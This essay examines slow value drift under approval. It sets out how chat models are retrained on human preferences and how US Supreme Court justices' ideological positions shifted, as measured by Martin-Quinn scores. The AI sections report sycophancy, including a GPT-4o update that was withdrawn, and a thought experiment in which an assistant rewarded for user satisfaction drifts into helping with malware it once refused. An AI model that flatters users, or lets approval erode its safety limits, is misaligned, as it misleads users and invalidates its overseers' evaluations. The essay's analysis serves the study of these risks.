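# Slow value drift in systems that keep learning from audience approval

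## What it means for values to drift under approval

Value drift happens when the values of a person, an institution or an AI system change gradually and cumulatively without anyone deciding that they should. Dakara (2024), in *Value Drift*, a short reference entry on the AI Alignment Forum, describes the values of both people and machines as changing over time, often in ways nobody originally intended. One suspected cause is approval. Companies repeatedly retrain some AI systems on the reactions of the people who use or rate them, so that the answers people liked become more common. If a company keeps adjusting a system this way, do the system's values change, and would anyone notice?

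People have long had a similar suspicion about officials, that wanting a good reputation shifts their views over decades. A column in The Washington Times (2007) argued that press praise rewards judges who drift to the left, and that even judges with life tenure care about it. *Ideological Drift Among Supreme Court Justices* (Epstein, Martin and colleagues, 2007) disputes what it describes as the dominant view, that justices of the US Supreme Court arrive with firm outlooks and keep them.

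To cover both cases, "audience approval" here means any favourable reaction that feeds back to the one who acts, such as a thumbs-up, a rating, a vote, or praise from the press or peers. A judge can read a flattering profile and ignore it, whereas a chat model's developer runs software that turns the reactions directly into changes in the model.

### How a chat model learns from approval

A chat model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights, which training changes. The developer first trains the model to continue text, which makes it knowledgeable but hard to use. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B after only this first stage. Given the opening words of a sentence about who was US president in 2006, the model names George W. Bush, then continues with text about executive orders, plant breeders' rights and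 the calendar for 2009.

Further training, known as post-training, turns the model into an assistant. It usually begins with example answers for the model to learn from. For the models behind ChatGPT, humans or existing models write a broad set of ideal responses, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

Next the developer collects preferences. Typically a person sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one, sometimes on a scale that records how much better it is. Some developers instead ask for a score from one to five, or a thumb up or down. As Lambert points out, the winning answer need not be correct, only better than the other. The people choosing may be paid workers or ordinary users. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 lists "preference selection" among the jobs of its crowd workers, and chat products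 sometimes show users two answers side by side and ask which is better.

People cannot judge every answer the model will write during training, so the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict their choices. It gives each answer a score *r*. In the usual formula, the predicted chance that people prefer answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

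P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Equal scores give a chance of 50%, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of two points about 88%.

The last step is reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the software changes the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Left to run freely, this can carry the model a long way from where it started, so developers commonly add a penalty. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, set out the standard version, in which training seeks to maximise

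average reward − β × (divergence from the reference version)

The reference version is an earlier version of the model, normally the one this round of training started from. The divergence measures how differently the two versions distribute their answers, and β sets how strongly training penalizes that difference. The penalty restrains change within a single round, but it restrains the total change over many rounds only if the developer keeps the same reference version throughout.

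Some methods skip the separate reward model and train directly on the comparisons. Approval is rarely the only training signal. OpenAI considers whether an answer is correct, helpful, safe and consistent with the company's written rules of behaviour, as well as whether users like it, and the relative weights of these signals shape the result. For mathematics and code, developers also use rewards that a computer can check without an audience.

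Lambert lists sycophancy among the faults that human preferences bring into this process. Sycophancy means telling people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests. Raters reward it without being asked to, and developers' instructions for raters often don't cover it. It is an open question whether the person who wrote a prompt should also judge the answers, since that person has the most to gain from being agreed with.

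### Frozen models, periodic updates and continual retraining

Most of the praise that users give a chatbot never reaches its weights. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* gives the example of a user telling a model it did a good job, which changes nothing in the model. A chatbot that seems to remember earlier chats is consulting a separate store of notes, as it would an attached file. A model whose weights stay fixed after release is called frozen. Anthropic tells developers that Claude models with the same snapshot date are identical across platforms "and do not change". A frozen model's answers still vary with chance and with the text it receives, but these variations don't accumulate in its weights.

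Periodic updating replaces one frozen version with another. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in the year after its launch in May 2024, each with new post-training. Between releases, a developer can gather feedback, train a candidate and compare it with the version already in use. Approval still affects the model, but in batches, and someone decides each time whether to release the result.

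In continual retraining, developers routinely train a system on users' live reactions. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company behind the coding tool Cursor can release a new checkpoint (a saved version of the model's weights) as often as every five hours. The company tests each checkpoint before release, and the checkpoint then stays fixed while it serves users. So continual retraining differs from periodic updating partly in degree, with shorter intervals between updates and less time for anyone to think about each one.

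Continual learning is attractive because a frozen coding assistant will repeat a mistake in the hundredth session that the user corrected in the first. *Position* (2026) argues that deployed reinforcement learning should be continual, and that developers who largely ignore the feedback their systems receive give up performance indefinitely. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) predicts "major gains" from a deployed model that keeps learning from its own conversations, although its experiments used a fixed dataset.

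Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) presents a thought experiment about a coding assistant that refuses requests for help with malicious software. Some users push back and say they test security for a living, and most of them are telling the truth. If training rewards whatever leaves users satisfied, each of these exchanges makes refusal slightly less likely. After thousands of them, the assistant agrees to things it refused at release. Nobody attacked it or chose the new threshold, and the safety report written before release is no longer accurate. The example has no measurements behind it, but it shows what value drift under approval would look like.

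### What counts as drift

Here, values are stable tendencies to choose one kind of action over another across many situations. Observers can only infer a judge's values from behaviour, and a model's from behaviour or readings of its internal workings.

Bhatia and colleagues measured this with 550 questions that call for a judgement, such as whether a country should stop immigration, spread evenly over 11 topics. They put the same questions to each checkpoint, drew five answers per question, and had GPT-4o estimate how likely each answer was to support, oppose or stay neutral on the topic. The model's value on a topic is the average of those probabilities, so a model might score 0.3 support, 0.6 neutral and 0.1 oppose on immigration. Subtracting an earlier checkpoint's figures from a later one's gives the size of the change.

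Their use of "drift" covers any shift during training, including very fast ones. When they trained a small Llama model on example answers from real chatbot conversations, its neutral share on immigration rose by 0.38, almost all of it in the first 9% of that stage. Later training on a standard set of human preferences changed the model's values much less, though under one common algorithm support on climate change still rose by 0.20. Their explanation is that the preferred and rejected answers in such sets express nearly the same values, so comparing them teaches the model little about values. When they built a set in which the two answers clearly differed in values, preference training changed the model's values substantially. Approval should therefore move a value mainly when the answers people like and the answers they dislike differ in that value.

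Several other kinds of change, including sudden jumps, can be mistaken for slow drift. In April 2025, a single update made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic, and OpenAI began withdrawing it within days. Users could compare the new version with the one they had used the week before, a comparison that isn't available when change is slow.

An intended revision differs from drift because someone chose it. For example, Anthropic aims its post-training at the values in a document it calls Claude's constitution. If Anthropic rewrote a passage and retrained Claude to match, Claude's values might well change, but Anthropic would have chosen the change.

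Sometimes answers change only because the questions have changed. A judge who starts hearing many cases of a new kind may cast more liberal votes than before, even if she would still decide every old case the same way. OpenAI observed in 2025 that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice far more than a year earlier. An unchanged model would give more consoling answers to such users. Researchers can avoid this problem with models by asking every checkpoint the same questions, but they can't make a court hear the same cases every year.

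Behaviour can change while values stay the same, and this is the hardest case to distinguish from drift. Before OpenAI withdrew the April 2025 update, it reduced the flattery by editing the system prompt, the instructions a model receives with each conversation. This changed the model's answers without changing its weights, so deleting the new instructions would have restored the old behaviour. Justices can also change their votes in response to circumstances. *Drift, Draft, or Drag*, a study of how justices react to new colleagues, found that the Court as a whole tends to move against the ideological change a newcomer brings, most clearly in 1938–1948 and 1975–1995. The study interprets this movement as strategic, and justices can vote strategically without changing their convictions.

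Inexperience can also look like drift. *On the Perils of Drawing Inferences about Supreme Court Justices* (Epstein, Quinn and colleagues, 2019) recounts a dispute over whether justices vote erratically in their first year; one earlier study found settling-in effects in roughly half of the justices it examined. Anyone who measures drift from a justice's first term may be measuring these effects instead. Growing skill can mislead observers too. A commenter on the LessWrong essay *Value drift threat models* observes that an agent that gets better at pursuing an old goal can seem from outside to have stopped caring about it.

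A group such as a court can change because its members change their minds (conversion) or because different people take their seats (replacement). Only conversion involves anyone's values drifting. Epstein and colleagues concluded that the law could change without any turnover on the Court, although commentators tend to expect legal change to come from replacement. Conversion and replacement can also happen together, as when a newcomer's arrival prompts sitting justices to change their views.

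A product name such as ChatGPT is ambiguous in the same way. If each new version starts from the weights of the last, as in Cursor's cycle, changes can build up inside one continuing model, much as they might in a judge. OpenAI instead describes post-training as starting from a base model that has had no such training. If the company starts every update from such a model, a new version is closer to a new appointee. A gradual trend across versions would then come from the feedback data and reward settings that the developer carries forward, so an investigator would have to look there.

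### Four questions for every case

The same four questions apply to a judge, a central banker and a coding agent.

The audience may be voters, newspaper reporters, paid raters or paying users. These groups like different things, and an official or a model may answer to several of them at once.

An elected judge may wait years for a verdict from the voters, while a model that is continually retrained can receive feedback several times a day. If drift is the sum of small steps, more frequent feedback allows it to accumulate faster.

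Anyone claiming that values have drifted needs to specify what changed and how they measured it. Votes, sentences, refusals and flattering remarks can all be counted, but each count is open to the confusions described above. A measure that keeps the questions constant and compares the results with an early, settled baseline is more reliable than one that does neither.

Stable values alone are weak evidence that approval has no influence, because a restraint may be counteracting it. For officials, possible restraints include life tenure, precedent and professional norms. For models, they include the penalty for diverging from the reference version, tests before release, and reward signals that do not depend on being liked. OpenAI believes that its April 2025 changes, taken together, weakened the main reward signal that had been keeping sycophancy in check.

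## How far US Supreme Court justices moved during their tenure

In October 2005 President George W. Bush promised reporters that Harriet Miers, his latest nominee to the Supreme Court, would have the same philosophy in 20 years. Few people who wrote about the Court would have found the promise odd. The law professor David Strauss had just told readers not to believe that another nominee, John Roberts, might grow more moderate in office. Nominees have usually spent decades arguing, teaching or judging, and once they have life tenure they can vote as they think.

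A justice's career average doesn't show whether the justice moved over time. One who casts 80% conservative votes for 15 years and 20% for the next 15 has the same average as one who casts 50% throughout. The evidence that seemed to support Strauss relied on such averages. Epstein and colleagues compared the votes justices cast between 1953 and 2005 with scores that researchers had derived from newspaper editorials, which described each nominee as liberal, moderate or conservative before the Senate voted. The correlation between these scores and each justice's share of conservative votes was 0.80, where 1 would be a perfect match.

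Some researchers counted votes in each of the Court's yearly terms. The political scientist Sidney Ulmer found that Hugo Black and William O. Douglas both started as relative moderates on civil liberties, became much more supportive, and then became less supportive again towards the end of their tenures. In 1998 Epstein and co-authors examined 16 justices and found that nine had changed on civil liberties. By 2007 she and her colleagues no longer trusted either result, because neither study had properly accounted for changes in the cases before the Court.

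### Separating the justice from the cases

Suppose a justice upholds police searches of homes if the police had a warrant, but not otherwise. In her first term, nine of the ten search cases involve no warrant, and she votes for the defendant nine times. In her second term, nine of the ten involve a warrant, and she votes for the defendant once. Her rate of voting for defendants falls from 90% to 10%, though her views haven't changed. The Court largely picks its own cases, so the mix of cases changes all the time.

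Martin and Quinn, who wrote the 2007 article with two others, had devised a way to estimate the positions of justices and cases together. They place each justice on a left-right line at an ideal point, the position the justice would vote for if unconstrained. Each case has a cut point on the same line, midway between the two possible outcomes, and justices on opposite sides of it tend to vote differently. For the moderate justice above, the cut points moved from her right to her left between the two terms.

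The chance of a given vote depends on both the case and the justice:

P(justice j votes to reverse the lower court in case k) = Φ(α_k + β_k × θ_j,t)

θ_j,t is the ideal point of justice j in term t, with higher numbers further to the right. β_k measures how sharply case k divides left from right. It is positive if conservatives are more likely to reverse, negative if liberals are, and near zero if ideology has little to do with the case. α_k raises or lowers the chance of reversal for every justice. The cut point is −α_k/β_k. Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, converts any number into a probability, so that 0 becomes 50%, 1 becomes 84% and −1 becomes 16%.

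If α_k is −0.5 and β_k is 1, the cut point is 0.5. A justice at 1.5 has an 84% chance of voting to reverse, and a justice at −0.5 has a 16% chance. The information comes from which justices vote together in cases that divide the Court, as Legalytics' *Measuring the Justices* explains, so nobody has to label the result liberal or conservative.

A second formula lets a justice move:

θ_j,t = θ_j,t−1 + a random step from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance Δ

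A justice's ideal point each term starts from the previous term's and may shift a little in either direction. Δ sets how large these shifts tend to be. A value of zero would fix each justice's position for life, while a very high value would make each term's estimate independent of the others. In their original 2002 paper, Martin and Quinn set Δ at 0.1 for nearly every justice, which makes a typical step about 0.3 points. Before any votes are included, the model therefore allows for a typical movement of about one point over ten terms, since some steps cancel others. The scores run from about −6 (Douglas) to about +4 (Clarence Thomas), with a standard deviation of roughly 2.

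The ideal points and cut points can't be read directly from the votes, so the software estimates each from the other. It uses the votes and estimated cut points to locate the justices, then uses the votes and those locations to update the cut points. When the three most liberal justices vote one way and the other six vote the other way, for example, the cut point probably lies between the third and the fourth. Repeating these two steps many times produces a large collection of plausible histories of the Court. The probability that Sandra Day O'Connor was more liberal in 2000 than in 1985 is the share of those histories in which she was. All the justices can be placed on one scale because their careers overlap. Earl Warren never sat with Antonin Scalia, for example, but William Brennan sat with both.

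### Who moved, and when

Epstein and colleagues applied this method to the 26 justices who had served at least ten terms between 1937 and 2005. Twelve moved left, including Harry Blackmun, O'Connor, David Souter, John Paul Stevens and the conservative chief justice William Rehnquist, whose shift surprised the researchers. Seven moved right: Black, Harold Burton, Felix Frankfurter, Robert Jackson, Stanley Reed, Scalia and Byron White. Warren Burger, Douglas and the second John Harlan moved in both directions. Only Stephen Breyer, Frank Murphy, Potter Stewart and Thomas stayed roughly where they were.

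Seven justices moved right during their tenure, but only two of them, Scalia and White, served after the 1970 term, which was Black's last. The common remark that justices who drift always drift left therefore describes recent decades better than the whole period.

The timing varied. Warren moved left after his first term or two and stayed there. Anthony Kennedy moved left early and had been flat since the early 1990s. O'Connor's votes barely changed in her first ten terms or so, and then she moved slowly left for the rest of her 25 years. Of the three careers, hers most resembles slow value drift. By their tenth terms, 23 of the 26 justices differed significantly from their first terms, and nearly ten of them had begun to differ only around then. These justices served 21 years on average, so one who voted as the president had hoped for the first decade could still drift during the second.

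A justice's ideal point typically differed from the value predicted from the editorials by about 1.0 in the first term and about 1.4 in the tenth, an increase of 37%. The overall relationship between editorials and ideal points hardly changed, which means the justices scattered around the prediction instead of moving away from it as a group.

Some of this movement probably changed the law. In *Grutter v. Bollinger* (2003), the Court upheld a law school's affirmative action programme by five votes to four, with O'Connor in the majority. By then she was the median justice, the one in the middle of the nine, whose vote usually decides a close case. Epstein and colleagues estimate that the Court would have had a 32% chance of supporting the law school if it had heard the case in the 1994 term.

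### Blackmun, Frankfurter and Scalia

President Richard Nixon appointed Blackmun in 1970 as a law-and-order conservative. The editorials implied an ideal point of 1.69, and his first-term score was 1.86. A companion article by Epstein and colleagues about justices' first years reports an average of −0.19 for the rest of his career. That is a fall of about two points, or one standard deviation of all the scores, and the average understates how far he had moved by the end of his career. After his third term he was never again as conservative as in his first.

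Blackmun's death penalty votes shifted in the same way. In 1972 he dissented when the Court struck down the existing death penalty laws in *Furman v. Georgia*, and in 1976 he voted to uphold new ones in *Gregg v. Georgia*. Epstein and colleagues estimate that he would probably have switched sides if the Court had heard *Furman* in 1976, or *Gregg* at any time after 1985. In 1994 he wrote in a dissent, "I no longer shall tinker with the machinery of death."

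Frankfurter, by contrast, moved right. He began in the 1938 term slightly left of centre, close to the Court's likely median. His drift started almost at the beginning of his second term, and the probability that he was more conservative in later years than in his first few is close to 1. When he retired, only Harlan was further right.

Scalia also moved right, but with much less effect on the law. In his first two terms he was close to O'Connor at her most conservative, and he then became steadily more conservative. Epstein and colleagues compared his yearly ideal points with the cut points of three prominent cases, on sodomy laws, affirmative action and death sentencing. They would have expected a different vote from him only in the death sentencing case, and only in three terms of his career. He had started so far to the right of most cut points that moving further rarely took him across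 one. A clear statistical drift can therefore leave nearly every decision unchanged, while a smaller drift by a justice near the middle can matter far more.

### What the first years predict

Commentators were forecasting the rest of Roberts's and Samuel Alito's careers when the two had served barely a year or two. The companion article tests whether such forecasts are reliable. Earlier researchers had often compared a justice's first term with the average of all later terms, which can miss a large move late in a career. Epstein and colleagues instead compared the first term with each later term separately, and checked whether the justice had moved significantly in more than half of them.

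Twenty-two of the 26 justices moved ideologically during their tenure. Eleven became more liberal, nine became more conservative, and two, Douglas and Rehnquist, became more conservative and later more liberal. The leftward lean in the first study almost disappears in this one, so the apparent direction of drift on the Court depends partly on the choice of baseline.

The four exceptions are also a different four: Stewart, Kennedy, Burger and Murphy. Thomas counts as stable in one study and as moving right in the other, while Kennedy goes from moving to stable. Twenty justices count as movers in both studies, which seems a safer figure than the 22 that each reports. Murphy was the only one who never differed significantly from his first term.

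Most of the 22 justices began moving almost at once, so some of the movement may reflect new justices settling in rather than a gradual change in convictions. This early movement could still decide cases. In 1992 Souter joined a 5–4 majority against clergy-led prayer at public school graduations. Epstein and colleagues think that if the case had arrived a year earlier, in his first term, he would in all likelihood have voted to allow the prayer, perhaps reversing the outcome. They conclude that most new justices will move in a direction nobody can predict.

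### Did the justices move, or did the cases?

The law professor Ward Farnsworth replied to the drift article in *The Use and Limits of Martin-Quinn Scores to Assess Supreme Court Justices* (2007). He objected that the scores are based on patterns of agreement among nine people and not on the content of the cases, so a change in a justice's score could reflect a change in the justice, in the colleagues or in the questions before them. Martin and Quinn's cut points were meant to account for changes in the questions, and to some extent they do. If a term brings cases in which a conservative result is harder to accept, everyone votes more liberally, and the method correctly attributes the change to the cases. Farnsworth's objection still applies in at least two situations.

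Drift is hard to measure from votes when most of the Court moves together. The same votes can fit either all nine justices shifting right or the cases shifting left. Votes alone can't show which happened, so the method always assumes that the cases shifted, as Epstein and colleagues explain. If eight justices move right and the ninth stays still, the method will tend to show eight steady justices and one moving left. Blackmun claimed to be much like that ninth justice. He told a reporter in 1983 that he was no more liberal than before, and he maintained for years that the Court had moved around him.

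A justice who is conservative on some subjects and liberal on others can also appear to move when the mix of cases changes, because the method gives each justice a single position per term. The New York Times reporter Linda Greenhouse noted that Souter's first term had an unusually high share of criminal cases, the area in which he agreed most with Rehnquist. If he was tougher on crime than on other matters, a more ordinary docket the next year would have moved his score left without any change in his views. Some analysts likewise think White's rightward movement is an illusion, and that he was always conservative on law enforcement and liberal on individual rights.

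Because Martin and Quinn assume that justices move in small steps, their model tends to spread a sudden change of mind across several terms. A smooth curve is partly a result of that assumption, so it isn't enough on its own to show that a justice changed slowly.

Michael Bailey, a political scientist, tried to hold the scale constant over time by linking cases from different years. He set out the approach in *Comparable Preference Estimates across Time and Institutions for the Court, Congress, and Presidency* (2007) and developed it in a 2013 article. Some links come from people who take a position on a case they did not decide. A justice may write that the Court wrongly decided a case 20 years earlier, and presidents and members of Congress often say publicly which side they support. Bailey treats such statements as extra votes. An old case then has votes from people of several periods,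 so its cut point can serve as a fixed reference point for comparing their positions.

Another kind of link comes from the logic of the cases. A justice who would accept a search without a warrant should also accept the same search with one. This fixes the order of the two cut points in the estimates, even if the Court decided the cases decades apart. The approach resembles giving every version of an AI model the same questions, except that Bailey has to find the repeated questions in the historical record. A researcher has to judge what counts as taking a position, and justices choose which old cases to comment on. They usually choose famous ones, so the links are stronger for subjects such as abortion than for, say, tax.

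These objections apply least to Blackmun, because his change can be seen without any scale. In 1972, 1976 and 1994 he considered whether states may execute people, and his last answer was the opposite of his first. His 1972 dissent had already expressed abhorrence of the death penalty, so his private feelings may have changed less than his view of what a judge may do about them. That still counts as a change in values under the definition used here.

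The evidence that Souter moved is also fairly strong. He was probably the Court's median justice in his first two terms, but by 2005 he was closer to Stevens, its most liberal member, than to Kennedy, who served with him throughout. A general shift in the docket would have affected both Souter and Kennedy, so it could not have separated them, although a change in the mix of subjects might explain part of the gap.

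Comparisons across decades are much less reliable. Rehnquist's 1975 score of 4.22 places him to the right of Thomas's 2004 score of 3.45, but the comparison relies on a chain of small steps and on assumptions about 30 years of cases. On this evidence, most long-serving justices changed position relative to their colleagues, and at least a few changed their answers to specific questions, but "22 of 26" is not a count of justices who changed their minds.

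### The present Court

Martin and Quinn's published estimates run through the term that began in October 2024. The scores below come from *Provisional Data Report on the 2024 Term* (Epstein, Martin and Nelson, 2025), which also gives the percentage of each justice's votes that were liberal in cases that divided the Court.

| Justice | Score, 2023 term | Score, 2024 term | Liberal votes, 2023 | Liberal votes, 2024 |
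|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonia Sotomayor | −4.17 | −4.19 | 80% | 84% |
| Ketanji Brown Jackson | −2.60 | −2.80 | 79% | 88% |
| Elena Kagan | −2.07 | −1.85 | 80% | 72% |
| John Roberts | 0.43 | 0.33 | 30% | 44% |
| Amy Coney Barrett | 0.61 | 0.53 | 43% | 41% |
| Brett Kavanaugh | 0.52 | 0.56 | 27% | 38% |
| Neil Gorsuch | 1.10 | 1.10 | 43% | 39% |
| Samuel Alito | 2.51 | 2.53 | 17% | 16% |
| Clarence Thomas | 3.11 | 3.11 | 20% | 19% |

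Kavanaugh's row shows why the correction for cases matters. His score moved very slightly right, even though the liberal share of his votes rose by 11 percentage points in a year, which could be mistaken for a drift to the left. The share of divided cases in which the Court as a whole reached a liberal result also rose, from 37% to 50%, so most of the change in his record probably came from the cases.

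Small differences in rank mean little. Axios' *Supreme Court ideology continues to lean conservative, new data shows* (2023) reported preliminary scores for the 2022 term that put Alito to the right of Thomas for the first time. Thomas was further right again in both of the following terms, by about 0.6. The method also can't be used to identify the current median justice with any confidence. Epstein and colleagues give Barrett a 35% chance of being the median in the 2024 term, Kavanaugh 34% and Roberts 27%.

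Roberts has moved furthest among the justices with an older score available. Oregon State University's *Justices Serving on the Court 2010* lists him at 1.41 for 2010, so he has since moved about one point left, roughly half the fall from Blackmun's first term to his later average. Over the same period, Thomas has moved only about 0.2 from 3.34, and Kagan has moved about 0.4 further left from −1.43. Each new run of the model can revise earlier scores, so the smaller changes may not be real. Roberts's change is harder to dismiss, but it could have the same explanation as Blackmun's. Four of his eight colleagues joined after 2010, and the new majority may be taking cases in which conservatives ask for more than they did before. The published scores place Roberts in 2024 to the left of Kennedy in 2010, who was at 0.59, but testing whether he was would require their votes on the same cases.

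## Why justices move: the audience explanation and its rivals

A Supreme Court justice holds office for life, Congress can't cut the salary, and the only higher judicial post is chief justice. Reputation is therefore almost the only reward an audience can give, and it may matter a good deal to people who take the job. *The Company They Keep* (2019), by the law professor Neal Devins and the political scientist Lawrence Baum, argues that justices want esteem above all. *All Hail Ed Meese* (2019), a review of the book, points out that justices give up large future incomes for power and status.

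### The Greenhouse effect

The economist Thomas Sowell coined the phrase "Greenhouse effect" in a newspaper column in about 1992 to describe the idea that conservative justices move left to win favourable coverage. The name refers to Linda Greenhouse, who covered the Supreme Court for The New York Times. Laurence Silberman, a federal appeals judge, popularised the phrase the same year in a speech to the Federalist Society, a network of conservative and libertarian lawyers, according to the society's *Remembering Judge Laurence Silberman*. Silberman accused the Times's legal reporters of putting "activist heat" on new justices. In *High Court and Low Politics*, Sowell (2007) credited Silberman with identifying the weakness and claimed only the phrase as his own.

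According to Sowell, intellectuals who change their politics usually move right as they age, as Milton Friedman and Friedrich Hayek did, but Republican appointees to the Court had moved left. He thinks liberal journalists and law professors press them to do so by portraying justices who drift left as compassionate or brilliant and those who don't as narrow or even stupid. Sandra Day O'Connor at first voted with William Rehnquist more than four-fifths of the time, then moved left and won praise as a centrist. Anthony Kennedy moved left after harsh early criticism and won the same praise.

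Liberal commentators would praise a liberal vote whatever the reason for it, so praise that follows a vote is weak evidence that the hope of praise produced it. Kennedy is also an awkward example, because his estimated position moved left early and was flat from the early 1990s, while the praise and criticism went on for decades. Perhaps approval had already moved him as far as it could. Or perhaps conservatives had misjudged him, and much of what later disappointed them was there from the start. They had first celebrated him as "Bork without the beard", according to Harvard Law School's *Professor Hanson on the Supreme Court's Drifters*, after Robert Bork, the conservative whom the Senate had rejected for the same seat.

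In On the Media's *Other Greenhouse Effect*, Greenhouse described the phrase "Greenhouse effect" as a "bank shot" by conservatives who were furious with Kennedy but couldn't attack a sitting justice, so they aimed at the press instead. She saw no direct evidence that justices thought about journalists and scholars when deciding cases. But she accepted that justices belong to the elite, "in a kind of a feedback loop", and that it isn't surprising if they come to pay attention to it.

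Influence could also reach a justice who never reads newspapers. A Newsweek article on the Greenhouse effect describes how elite law schools produce many of the clerks who draft the justices' opinions, as well as the professors whom reporters quote. On this view, the influence is strongest on justices who arrive without firm conservative views. But justices choose their own clerks, so a justice who hires more liberal clerks may already have become more liberal.

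### Which audience matters

In *Judges and Their Audiences* (2006), Baum extends the idea to several audiences, including the public, a judge's colleagues, the legal profession and the judge's social circle, and finds evidence that they influence judges. Baum and Devins (2010), in *Why the Supreme Court Cares About Elites, Not the American People*, argue that nearly all justices care more about academics, journalists and other elites than about public opinion. They think this is especially true of swing justices, who often decide the most visible cases. McGinnis (2019), another reviewer of their book, is persuaded by the reasoning that justices, like other people, want the approval of their peers and allies, whereas ordinary people understand little of what the Court does.

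Under the audience explanation, a justice can drift without deliberately pandering. In SCOTUSblog's *Ask the authors*, Devins and Baum describe the search for approval as conscious or subconscious, and its influence as subtle. Asked whether Harry Blackmun had exchanged a conservative audience for a liberal one, they answered that people's social identities can change with their situations, and pointed to liberal elites in law and the news media. Blackmun's situation changed when he wrote *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 opinion that established a right to abortion, less than three years after joining the Court. The opinion won him new admirers. If their approval affected his later votes, one decision could have started a long drift by changing whose approval he cared about.

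The same motive can also keep a justice's views from shifting. Once conservative lawyers have their own conferences and journals and can build a judge's reputation themselves, a conservative justice can ignore The New York Times and still enjoy the respect of people who matter to him. Devins and Baum use the justices' ties to rival elites to explain how the Court came to divide along party lines. The political scientist Amanda Hollis-Brusky had similarly argued in 2015 that the Federalist Society acts as an audience that keeps conservative judges from drifting left.

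This is the strongest version of the audience explanation because it accounts for both why O'Connor moved left and why Samuel Alito did not. But with enough audiences to choose from, someone can always find one that would have liked whatever a justice did. To test the explanation fairly, researchers have to identify the audience before looking at the votes.

Agreement between justices and an elite doesn't show that the justices want its approval, either. When the Court struck down laws against gay sex in 2003, 75% of people with postgraduate degrees agreed with the ruling, compared with 51% of people with less education. The justices have postgraduate degrees too, so they would tend to share those views even if they didn't want anyone's approval.

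Elite criticism may also persuade justices. In 1940 the Court allowed schools to make children salute the flag, and 31 of the 39 law review articles about the decision condemned it. Three years later the Court reversed itself. William O. Douglas reportedly remarked that Hugo Black had changed his mind because he had been reading the papers. But law review articles contain arguments as well as disapproval, and a justice may have found the arguments convincing. Two new justices had also joined the Court by then.

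### The Federalist Society comparison

Membership of the Federalist Society identifies a justice's audience in advance. Lynch's *The Conservative Ideological Drift of Federalist Society-Associated Justices* (2024) uses it in a statistical test that compares seven justices associated with the Society with eight other Republican appointees, over the terms from 1982 to 2021. Of the seven, Antonin Scalia had advised a student chapter, and Clarence Thomas, John Roberts, Alito, Neil Gorsuch, Brett Kavanaugh and Amy Coney Barrett had been members.

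For each justice in each term, Lynch calculated

average drift = (current score − first-term score) / years on the Court

using Martin and Quinn's scores. Alito went from 1.422 in the 2005 term to 2.473 in the 2021 term, an average drift of 0.066 points a year to the right. Lynch then estimated how drift varied with membership, holding constant the justice's first-term score, religion, service as chief justice, the term, and the number of fellow members on the Court.

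Members drifted right by about 0.12 points a year relative to otherwise similar non-members. The model predicts that members move right by 0.05 a year and non-members move left by 0.07. Over 15 years the gap would reach 1.8 points, about a quarter of the distance between the most liberal and most conservative justices in 2021. Removing William Brennan, a Democrat appointed by a Republican president, hardly changed the result. The number of fellow members on the bench made no detectable difference, so if the Society does influence its justices, the influence probably comes from outside the Court.

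Lynch's explanation is group polarization, the tendency of people in a like-minded group to end up more extreme than they began. That may happen because members want each other's approval or because they mostly hear arguments for one side, and his test can't distinguish between these causes.

The bigger problem is the small number of justices. Lynch's 241 observations come from only 15 careers, and each figure for a justice uses almost the same information as the previous year's. He groups the observations by justice to allow for this, but the usual correction is unreliable with so few groups. Warren Burger, a Republican appointee who served until 1986, is missing from his list. His data also show Catholic justices drifting right by about 0.1 points a year relative to Protestants, an effect almost as large as that of membership, and he had no particular reason to expect it. Religion may matter,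 but many traits might appear to matter in a sample of 15 people.

Membership in the Society isn't random, either. Republican presidents have come to rely on the Society when choosing nominees, so members may be people whose convictions were already firm. This selection would explain why members don't move left, but it doesn't explain as well why they move right.

Roberts has moved about one point left since 2010, despite his membership. In Lynch's model, being chief justice accounts for part of such movement, but the only chief justices in his data are Roberts and Rehnquist. Later scores are a small additional check. By the 2024 term, Alito and Thomas were each about 0.06 points to the right of Lynch's 2021 figures, less than half the shift that 0.05 points a year would produce.

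### Washington experience and early convictions

The law professor Michael Dorf proposed a simpler rule in *Does Federal Executive Branch Experience Explain Why Some Republican Supreme Court Justices "Evolve"* (2006). He asked why some Republican appointees become more liberal than they were, or than people expected, while others remain as conservative as predicted. His answer, quoted in ABA Journal's *Supreme Court Report*, is that since Nixon, appointees who have worked in the federal executive branch do not evolve and "those who lack such experience evolve". O'Connor, Kennedy, David Souter, John Paul Stevens and Blackmun had no such experience, while Scalia, Thomas, Roberts and Alito did.

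Figures from Baum's book show a similar pattern. They compare how often justices supported civil liberties claims in their first two terms and in their seventh to tenth, grouped by whether the justices had lived in Washington before their nomination.

| Group | Justices | Average change in support (percentage points) | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans new to Washington | 9 | +11.1 | −0.3 to +34.8 |
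| Republicans already in Washington | 4 | −4.7 | −6.9 to −2.3 |
| Democrats | 5 | −1.5 | −11.6 to +6.9 |

The two Republican groups don't overlap. By chance alone, the four justices already in Washington would have the four lowest figures among the 13 Republicans only once in 715 times. That would be impressive if someone had predicted the division beforehand, but researchers who already know which justices disappointed Republicans can try many traits until one fits. Earl Warren and Souter also account for much of the newcomers' average, which falls to 5.8 without them. The figures are raw voting percentages, not corrected for changes in the Court's cases.

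Greenhouse argues from experience that moving to Washington in mid-life puts people in a very different world and opens their minds to new ideas, whereas Alito had spent his whole career on the federal payroll. An audience explanation would fit just as well, because newcomers have to find a new social circle, while a former Justice Department lawyer already has one. Presidents may also know more about the views of people who have worked in an administration. In that case, executive service would help presidents avoid surprises without making justices' views any more stable.

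*Executive Branch Socialization and Deference on the U.S. Supreme Court* (2024) found a clear correlation between justices' past service in the executive branch and their support for it in cases about executive power from 1942 to 2007. It argues that the experience may itself make justices more deferential, rather than merely signal views they already held. But deference to presidents is narrower than conservatism, and a former official could remain deferential while moving left on abortion or the death penalty.

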